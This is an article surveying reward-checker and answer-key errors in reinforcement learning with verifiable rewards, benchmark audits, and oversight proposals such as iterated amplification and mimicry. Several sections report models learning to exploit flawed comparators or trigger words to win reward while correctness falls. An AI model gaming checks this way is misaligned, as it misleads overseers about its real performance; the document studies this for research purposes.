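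The choice of keyword mattered even more. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% with one keyword and 0.6% with another. The model adopted the style of answer in which each keyword normally appeared, rather than just inserting the keyword into its usual answers. That style had mostly sound working for the first keyword, but for the second it involved making up results.

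Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*. They take all the responses that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage each would have received from an exact checker, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. The effect on training also depends on how often the trigger appears at the start:

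| | Responses with the trigger tend to be better | Responses with the trigger tend to be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger is common at the start | Improvement stops early | Accuracy collapses |
| Trigger is rare at the start | Trigger spreads and improvement stops early | Trigger dies out and does no harm |

An overseer with occasional access to an exact checker can prevent some of this damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on one training step in ten, models that would have stopped improving early kept learning. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the trigger still spread to nearly all responses, but the model learned to combine it with correct working.

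### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

A developer watching a training run can see the reward rise but not whether the accepted answers are right. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when reward rises while correctness falls. The share of correct responses is the share the checker accepts multiplied by the share of accepted responses that are right. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%. The reward rises by 10 percentage points, but the share of correct responses falls from 42% (0.60 × 0.70) to 38.5% (0.70 × 0.55).

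Moya and colleagues also prove that the complete training record isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. The record contains every question, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters throughout training. But the same checker could give the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is right and in one where some are wrong. Training would then proceed identically in both worlds and leave the same record. Telling them apart requires information about correctness that didn't come from the checker, such as a direct check of some answers.

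To demonstrate the problem, the team trained a small language model to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so *J* can't have been negative during training, and it was still just above 0 at the end, when nearly every answer was wrong.

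The team then repeated the training with direct checks of accepted responses. They used the wrong answers these checks found to calculate a correction that made such answers less likely without changing the overall acceptance rate. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Both results depend on the direct checks being right, which was easy to ensure in a digit puzzle but is the hardest condition to meet for an overseer less capable than the model.

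### What happened with real comparators

The faults in these experiments were deliberate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied the comparators that developers use to train models in mathematics. They first measured the comparators' accuracy on a fixed set of answers, then trained a model with several of the comparators.

For the fixed set, they collected 8,000 responses to questions from four datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference, and agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The team measured each comparator's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, and its *recall*, the share of right answers it accepts, which equals 1 minus the false rejection rate.

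Rule-based comparators almost never accepted a wrong answer, with a precision of about 99% or more. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of only 86%, but in their detailed results only the simplest of the three programs they tested, which mostly compares strings of characters, averaged that low. The other two averaged 92% and 93%. All three did worse on the hardest of the four datasets, and recall fell to between 35% and 58% on general science questions.

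Recall also fell as the answering models became more capable, probably because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. A comparator that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

To recover correct answers that the rules missed, Huang and colleagues built combined comparators in which Math-Verify judged each answer first and a language model reconsidered only those it had rejected. They used these to train Qwen2.5-7B on a mathematics dataset called DeepscaleR. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training:

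| Comparator used for the reward | Precision on fixed answers | Recall on fixed answers | Best average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 |
| With an off-the-shelf language model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 |
| With the same language model after the team fine-tuned it to compare answers | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 |
| With General-Verifier, a comparator fine-tuned by other researchers | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 |

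Adding the off-the-shelf model raised the score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Training longer with Math-Verify alone didn't raise the score as much.

Fine-tuning further improved the comparator on the fixed answers. When the language model reconsidered the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. As an independent check during training, Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o grade the model's new answers to 1,000 training questions. At about step 450, the reward from the fine-tuned comparator rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades did not. Those grades and the benchmark scores later fell steeply. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, so it understates the damage.

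The same comparator failed on two other datasets. On a second mathematics set, Skywork-OR1, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400. The model trained with it reached a best score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for Math-Verify alone and 60.6 with General-Verifier. On science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. The best score on a graduate-level science test was 35.9, slightly below the model's 36.4 before training, compared with 41.4 for Math-Verify alone and 45.0 with General-Verifier.

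The table shows that scores on the fixed answers did little to predict which comparator the model would exploit. With Math-Verify judging first, the off-the-shelf comparator and the fine-tuned one differed by about half a percentage point in both precision and recall, yet the model exploited only one of them. The fixed answers came from a model that had never been rewarded for satisfying these comparators, so they included few of the kind that training later produced.

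Huang and colleagues present fine-tuning as a source of vulnerability, but their evidence for this is mixed. They used three fine-tuned comparators in training, and only their own failed. The models trained with General-Verifier showed no sign of exploiting it, and neither did a model trained with xVerify, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. The gap between xVerify's reward and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004.

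A comparator isn't necessarily safe just because a model didn't exploit it during training. In separate tests, the off-the-shelf comparator accepted several kinds of deliberately worthless answers more than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they trained wasn't capable enough to discover these weaknesses, in which case a stronger model might find them.

### How general the pattern is

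Gupta and Joshi's synthesis suggests that Huang and colleagues' results are typical. In another study, models collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems because they had learned to make a language-model judge accept wrong answers. Rule-based checkers can fail in the same way if they test something easier than the intended task. In one logic task, the reward from such a checker began to diverge from true performance after about 250 training steps.

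Other false acceptances turned out to be harmless on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined training with programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The tests inflated the reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and false acceptances didn't become more common over 800 training steps. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a limited set of tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

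More accurate comparators don't always produce much better models. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers, but in a study by its developers, using it for the reward improved results by only 0.8 points. However, Gupta and Joshi, citing Yan and colleagues, report that training with judges of 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, while judges of 92% or more improved it.

Wrong references are a separate problem, because even a perfect comparator will reward answers that match them. Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers, which resembles training by an overseer that shares the model's mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Only rechecking the references helped; a mathematical correction designed for random errors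 didn't, even with the true error rate supplied.

A loss of under 10 points seems small for a model trained entirely on wrong references. Part of the reason may be that some models improve on these benchmarks almost regardless of the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. When given only the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems.

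This weakens the evidence that training tolerates errors. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The 72.0% score in the run with 40% of rewards reversed also comes from a Qwen model tested on MATH-500. The objection applies less to the evidence that learnable errors cause harm, because a model's familiarity with a test would tend to hide a decline in its scores.

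### Training on similarity to a reference text

For summaries, translations and other free text, the comparator usually returns a similarity score instead of a verdict. Researchers used such scores as rewards long before RLVR. In 2017, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a summarising model using only ROUGE, which measures word overlap, as the reward. It had the highest ROUGE scores of their models, but human readers found its summaries the least readable. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE score and found that quality soon stopped improving, at a lower level than when they selected with a model trained on human preferences.

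Translation developers also optimize for newer metrics. Some train their systems to score well on a metric, and others have the system write several translations and keep the highest-scoring one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that both practices can inflate a system's scores. For most language pairs, the ranking combined three trained metrics with two language-model judges, which were included partly to offset this bias. However, some developers had also used the same judging method as a reward.

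For English into Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first overall and had the best score on both trained metrics that used a reference. But GPT-4.1, judging without a reference, ranked it seventh, giving it 75.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5. Tuning the system to the trained metrics could produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise if GPT-4.1 prefers the style of large language models, and it did give its own translations the second-highest score.

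The organisers planned for human ratings to replace the automatic ranking, but people could rate only about 18 systems for each language pair, chosen largely by automatic rank. A good system that hadn't been tuned to the metrics could therefore lose its place in the human evaluation to a worse one that had. Systems without human ratings kept their automatic rank as their final rank.

### When BLEU worked as a reward

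More recent experiments have gone better. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions, even though BLEU had a poor reputation and earlier training with similar rewards had been unstable and produced poor output. They first tested whether BLEU could predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. With five reference answers written by language models, it agreed with people 74% of the time, compared with about 77% for two large reward models trained on human preferences and 65% for always choosing the longer response.

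BLEU's agreement with human judgments depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 61% with one from a very small model, which is worse than choosing by length.

The team then trained three models on 5,000 instructions, most of them writing tasks, with one reference for each. They compared BLEU with a reward model and with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate the references directly. These are average scores on four benchmarks of instruction following:

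| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |

Training with BLEU as the reward came within 2.4 points of training with the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama. Human evaluators rated responses from the two kinds of trained model about equally. Random rewards produced little or no improvement, so the gains came from the content of the references. But for Llama, training the model to imitate the references worked better than using BLEU to reward similarity to them.

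It probably helped that the models could already write fluently, that the references were better than what they could write, and that each model made only one pass through 5,000 instructions, which gave it little time to learn ways of raising BLEU without writing better. All three models still scored below their developers' fully trained versions, so the experiment didn't reach the point where a good answer has to differ from the reference to improve on it, which is where a model that is already better than its overseer starts.

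### The probability of the reference as a reward

Another approach removes the separate comparator and measures how likely the model itself is to give the reference answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lets the model reason about a question and write an answer, then replaces that answer with the reference. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment of the reference, and the reward is based on the average of these probabilities. Reasoning that leads towards the reference raises the average and so receives a higher reward.

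When a question has a single correct answer with only one possible wording, rewarding the model with the probability it assigns to the whole reference gives the same average reward as exact matching. If the model would write the reference 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, exact matching gives a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. A probability reward gives 0.3 every time, so it doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to sample.

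Yu and colleagues average the probabilities of the reference's parts instead of multiplying them, because one unexpected word can dominate a product. Suppose a three-part reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the cube root of the product rises from 0.18 to 0.32, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the reference gets without any reasoning, so the model earns little for answers it could have guessed.

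They trained models on questions outside mathematics and tested them on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 with this reward and 52.6 with a rule-based comparator, while a model trained with a language-model comparator averaged 52.0. The advantage over the rule-based comparator was larger for Llama 3.1 8B (42.3 against 38.5) and smaller for Gemma 2 2B (26.0 against 25.3). The Qwen advantage is only one point, so it mainly shows that a separate comparator isn't always necessary.

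The reward still depends on the wording of the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that rewards of this kind score correct paraphrases too low, because a model that strongly favors one wording may assign a low probability to another. Even so, on general questions, Yu and colleagues' reward scored a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time. Counting ties as half, the figure was 69% for a language-model comparator and 61% for a rule-based one.

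Probability rewards can also give credit to wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) measures how likely the model is to produce the reference given the answer it has already produced. In an example where the reference is 14, the answer 14 gets a reward of 0.752 and the answer 13 gets 0.313. Like the tolerance rule in Xin's audit, this partial credit suits estimates but not exact counts. The risk is smaller than in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, where the checker rewarded close and exact answers equally, because here the model can still more than double its reward by getting the answer right.

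## Audits of answer keys and graders in use

Most of the error rates so far come from experiments designed to study comparators. Several teams have instead re-examined existing verdicts from benchmarks and training checkers to find out whether the model, the comparator or the reference answer was wrong. They usually started with answers marked wrong, and often found that the model was right.

### Correct answers rejected

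The largest of these audits, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers 226,000 rejected answers to mathematics problems. The team had a small reasoning model answer each problem four times in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a training set of more than 250,000 problems with reference answers. They compared the final answers with the references using Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker widely used in training, and kept the responses that had a properly marked final answer but failed the comparison. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 Mini, then compared these answers with the references. The team counted a rejection as false only if both models accepted the answer, and by that standard 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct.

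The most common cause was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference. The second was formatting, such as a missing space, and the third was notation, such as writing an interval where the reference has an inequality. People read 200 of the answers that both models had accepted and found only one that was wrong, because part of it was missing. This suggests that the two models rarely accepted wrong answers, but the check didn't measure how many correct answers they rejected, so the true share may be above 38.5%.

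The figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The model wrote about a million responses, so at most about 775,000 passed. Even if all of those were correct, the checker rejected about 10% of the correct answers (87,000 of 862,000). Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

The share of mistaken rejections also rises as models improve. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, the checker rejects 80 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistaken. If the model is right on 980, the checker rejects 98 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 83% of its rejections are mistaken.

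This helps to explain the much higher figure that Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found for a stronger model. On four physics benchmarks, they collected the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed under the original grading. Physics PhD students then decided what had gone wrong in each case:

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Question or reference at fault | Comparator at fault | Model at fault |
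|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Nearly all the comparator's errors come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rules to compare answers. On one PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the reference was √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, but the comparator gave the model no credit.

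The students also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have swayed them. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. A third review settled these disagreements, most of which were about whether the question or the comparator was at fault. In 22 cases, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in no more than 34 of the 250 cases.

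Programming mistakes can make a grader reject most correct answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. On a set of tax questions from the LegalBench collection, the grader deleted decimal points before reading the amount, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference was $259,487. It also rejected every whole-number answer when the reference was zero. Correcting both faults, without changing the answers or references, raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the three models tested.

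### Wrong reference answers

Leading specialists also make mistakes in their own answer keys. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. To avoid comparator errors, the team rewrote the problems so that the answers were numbers instead of formulas.

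When the physicists first graded GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, it seemed to have failed several problems. They then found subtle errors in their own solutions to all but one of these problems. Once they corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Most of the mismatches were the overseer's mistakes, as the mismatch formula predicts for a model more accurate than its overseer. A later check found two problems that left a convention open, so the key now accepts every convention the models used.

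The most closely studied answer key is the one for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and that only questions the models failed went on to human review.

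A question with a wrong reference passes this filter more easily than a sound one, because a correct answer doesn't match the reference. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong references, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter lets through 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong references rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers could have removed many of the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

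In 2025 FutureHouse used one of its AI tools for searching scientific literature, along with a group of experts, to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. HLE's organisers later ran their own check and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset.

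In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with experts, using models as a cross-check. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 (some only in the worked solution) and classed 689 as uncertain. Where they changed the question or the reference answer, seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions and between 43% and 52% on the revised ones. But models suggested some of the repairs, so part of the gain may come from reference answers that moved towards answers models tend to give.

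A small slip can spoil an answer key, as in one of the faulty physics questions that Ansari and colleagues found in HLE. Two observers in relative motion look at the same four stars. The first sees equal angles between every pair. The second sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j. The answer in the key was −√2, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2.

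By the theory of relativity, the quantity

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / ((1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂))

is the same for both observers. It equals 1 for the first observer, who sees equal angles, so it equals 1 for the second as well. Therefore

(1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

The reviewer found that the key used the right formula but contained a mistake in the final arithmetic. A direct check would have exposed the error without anyone having to solve the problem. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative, and the answer can't be −√2.

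### A disputed tax bill, from first verdict to last

Xiao and Cai's audit of another benchmark, RuleArena, also shows how correcting a key changes the scores of several models. Its tax questions ask how much a household owes, or how much it should get back, and a program calculated the reference answers. In one case the program's answer was a refund of $387, so the grader would reject a model that said the household owed $703. Xiao and Cai traced the calculation through the tax form:

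| Step | Original reference | Corrected reference |
|---|---|---|
| Line 18 | $7,102 | $7,102 |
| Line 21 | $8,192 | $8,192 |
| Line 22: line 18 minus line 21 | −$1,090 | $0 |
| Other taxes minus payments | $703 | $703 |
| Result | $387 refund | $703 owed |
| Verdict on an answer of $703 owed | Rejected | Accepted |

The dispute can be settled from the form, which requires entering zero on line 22 if the result is zero or less. The program had left this rule out. When Xiao and Cai added it and recalculated every case, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed.

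Regrading the answers that three models had already given raised the number accepted from 209 to 224 for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT-6 Luna, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4. The gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4, so the faulty key had also distorted the comparison between models.

One of Haiku's answers went from accepted to rejected when Xiao and Cai corrected the references and then regraded every answer. Haiku had the correct value of zero at the step in question, but other mistakes had brought its total to the same wrong figure as the original reference. Rechecking only the rejected answers would have missed this case.

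Wrong reference answers can do more harm when a model sees them. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some reference answers as steps that are already solved, and Xiao and Cai found that some of the amounts in these answers were too low. To measure the effect, they tested three models on 69 cases adapted from the benchmark. Haiku answered 50 correctly with the original amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and all 69 with no amounts. The other two models also answered all 69 correctly with no amounts, and between 64 and 68 with either the original or the corrected amounts.

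### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

HLE's organisers tried to limit this problem when they collected questions. They encouraged contributors who saw a model reach the right answer by faulty reasoning to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer options.

Measuring how often flawed reasoning leads to an answer that matches the key requires grading the whole solution. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran a system built from open models three times on 100 GPQA questions. The system rewrote each answer as a series of steps and approved it only if the system's own judges accepted every step. It approved 105 answers, of which 92 matched the key. A language model from outside the system then graded the reasoning without seeing the key. It rejected the reasoning behind 25 of the 92 matching answers, or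 27%.

No person checked these verdicts, and they depend heavily on which model does the grading. Other graders, built from open models, accepted 89% to 94% of the same solutions, but pairs of them agreed about as often as expected by chance. The outside grader also saw a shortened version of each solution, so it may have rejected some because the shortening removed a necessary detail.

In *HLE-Verified*, experts, with some help from models, graded the reference solutions instead of models' responses. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first screening, 59.6% had a valid final answer and 65.9% had an invalid worked solution. These shares add up to 125.5%, so at least a quarter of the questions had both. Zhai and colleagues count missing steps and garbled notation as faults, so the share with wrong reasoning is probably lower. In a human check of MT-Bench's model-written references,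 Krumdick and colleagues had also found correct answers with invalid reasoning.

Sometimes two mistakes cancel out. Xiao and Cai describe an example from DeonticBench, another benchmark of rule-based decisions. A reference program calculated the tax owed by Alice, who supports her father, Bob. The law allows $2,000 for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, but the total was still $4,000, so the grader accepted the final tax figure. The same program would give no allowance to a taxpayer with no dependants. An overseer who had checked only Alice's result would not know this before using the program on someone else.

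### What an audit of mismatches leaves out

Most of these audits started from disagreements. Xu and colleagues examined only rejected answers. Ansari and colleagues reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on the first four benchmarks, but not the 252 it had passed. Chandra and colleagues describe returning to the problems that Astra seemed to have got wrong. Starting from disagreements is an efficient way to find false rejections, but it misses wrong answers that match a wrong reference or that the comparator accepted by mistake.

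Correcting only the false rejections can even make a score less accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong references, and the comparator makes no mistakes:

| Reference | Model | Answers match | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 875 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Total | | 895 | 105 |

The model answers 900 questions correctly, or 90%. The original grading gives it 89.5%, which is nearly correct because the 25 false rejections and 20 false acceptances almost cancel out. Auditors who recheck all 105 mismatches will correct 30 references and give the model credit for 25 more answers, raising its score to 92%, which is further from the true 90%.

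Ansari and colleagues' results for a fifth benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, suggest how much such an audit can miss. Experts reviewed all 50 questions and found faults in 30. Under the original key, GPT-5.6 Sol had given an accepted answer to 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts, so at least 16 questions were both faulty and passed (36 + 30 − 50). An audit of only the questions that the model always failed would therefore have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. Some of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model can guess what the author intended, so the accepted answers to the faulty questions weren't necessarily all wrong.

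HLE's answer key probably shared few errors with the models its contributors used for screening, because the filter removed a question when a model matched the reference answer, even if that answer was wrong. Most benchmarks have no such filter, and HLE's does not protect against errors that its key shares with later models.

Error rates also depend on the type of comparator. On MATH-500, according to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same test rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. An audit that checks only rejections will therefore miss few of the comparator's own errors when the comparator is a strict rule and the references are right, but it can miss many when the comparator is a language model.

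The remedy is to check a random sample of the matches as well. Let *m* be the share of all answers that match, *a* the share of sampled matches that turn out to be wrong, and *b* the share of mismatches where the model was right. Then

estimated accuracy = *m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*b*

In the example, *m* is 0.895 and *b* is 25/105, or about 0.24. A random sample of 200 matches would contain four or five wrong answers on average, which puts *a* at about 0.022 and the estimated accuracy at 90%. A sample can't rule out rare errors. If auditors check 300 matches and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Shared mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, so it makes sense to sample more of those and weight the results to reflect the whole test.

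Auditors can find some faults without using any model's answers. Xiao and Cai tested the grader for an office task that requires an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. They submitted replies with the right costs but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and the grader gave these replies full marks. In PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether a series of actions breaks a policy, they looked for identical questions with different reference answers. The test set of 11,545 records contained 60 groups of such questions, so any model that always gives the same answer to the same question must disagree with at least 61 of the references. The conflicts don't show which references are wrong.

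Checking a sample of matches is useful only if the auditor can recognise a mistake that the key and the model's answer share. Auditors, like overseers, can be misled by seeing an answer too early, so it is safer to hide the key until they have tried the problem. For CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues similarly asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. In *TheoPhysEval*, some of the physicists used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes it more likely that a reference and Astra's answer contain the same error. Re-solving the problems behind a few of the 49 matching answers without AI would test for this.

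## Oversight proposals that rely on matching answers

An answer key can only cover questions that someone can already answer. To train models on other questions, researchers have proposed taking reference answers from a person working with AI help, from a weaker model, or from the most common answer of the model being trained. Training then pushes the model towards answers that nobody has confirmed, so the result depends on how often those answers are right and how readily the model copies the wrong ones.

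### Copying an overseer who has AI help

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model on questions that are too hard for one person. A person splits the question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to predict the combined answer from the original question alone. As the model improves, its copies become better assistants, so the person can use them to answer harder questions for the model to learn from.

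Christiano and colleagues compare the model's answer with that of a team, which is a person coordinating several copies of the model. A match shows that the model is right only if the team is right. Their key assumption is that the team does better than one copy alone. Errors also have to stay rare, because each round builds on answers from the round before.

One of their test tasks shows how errors could build up. The model learns a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to one of the 64, and has to say where an item ends up after *k* applications of the rule. The team splits the question in half:

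σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

Suppose the model reproduces the team's answer 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. On questions that take two or three applications of the rule, the team doesn't need the model's help, so the model is right 99% of the time. On questions that take four to seven, the team needs two answers from the model, so the team is right 98% of the time and the model 97%. On questions that take 32 to 63, the model is right only 73% of the time (0.99³¹), although it still matches the team 99% of the time.

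In the experiments, errors stayed rare enough for the method to work. On this task and four similar ones, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split and combine questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of true answers. The model was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated.

In these toy tasks, a program that split every question correctly took the person's place, so the results don't show whether people can split real questions well. As an example of a real question, Christiano and colleagues ask which of two designs for a public transport system is better. The answer depends partly on how the person weighs cost against service, so a mismatch might mean that the model made a mistake or only that it weighed the two differently.

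### Why the closest match can be the worst behaviour

Even a good overseer can be a poor reference for a model with different abilities. Paul Christiano argues in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, that a machine can be far better than people at many things and still be unable to do exactly what a person does. He finds copying attractive because a system that does only what its user would do should never scheme to take over the world unless the user would. If the user is bad at the task, the system can copy a user who has AI help.

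His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5% of the time. The robot can stack the blocks only by taking ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Christiano points out that by several natural measures, the best imitation is to fail every time:

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of doing the same as the person | Divergence of robot from person | How often an ideal observer can tell them apart | Blocks stacked |
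|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | ln 20, or about 3.0 | 97.5% | Never |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite | 100% | Always |

The divergence is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *r*(*b*) is the robot's probability of behaviour *b* and *h*(*b*) is the person's, then

divergence = Σ *r*(*b*) ln(*r*(*b*) / *h*(*b*))

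A robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20. A robot that always stacks slowly does something the person never does, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. A robot that fails half the time and stacks slowly the other half matches the person on only 2.5% of trials, and its divergence is still infinite.

Ordinary training on examples minimises the divergence in the other direction, of the person from the robot. This is infinite for both robots, because neither ever stacks quickly. Suppose instead that the robot stacks quickly once in 1,000 attempts. If it fails on all the others, the divergence is about 6.36. If it fails 5% of the time, like the person, and otherwise stacks slowly, the divergence is about 6.51. Failing is again the better match, because failures lower the divergence slightly and slow successes don't lower it at all.

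The trainer wants slow success, which the person never demonstrates. A model is in the same position as the robot if it can reach a correct answer only in a form its overseer never uses. If the overseer's occasional mistakes are the only answers the model can reproduce, rewarding matches favours those mistakes.

The problem disappears if the model can do everything the overseer can, because it can then copy the quick successes too. But a perfect copy would also fail 5% of the time, so it would be no more accurate than the overseer.

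### Rating answers or meeting halfway

Christiano's most direct remedy is to give up exact copying and have the system maximise a score. A rater could score how well each action achieves what the person intended, so slow stacking would score higher than knocking the blocks over. But the model would then search for whatever the rater scores highly, which brings back the danger of reward hacking. Christiano still calls this a sensible response and the only one that researchers understood well when he wrote.

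Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes an alternative in which the person performs the task in a way the system can copy. Hugh, the human overseer, always completes the task but tries to look like Arthur, the AI system, while Arthur tries to look like Hugh. Eva, a second AI system, tries to tell them apart. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, so stacking slowly would become Arthur's best way to match him.

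Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur can't learn to. Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human. If Arthur then spends the game chasing stars, he scores few points, even if he could have matched Hugh's score by other means. Hugh can fix this by not collecting stars anymore. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

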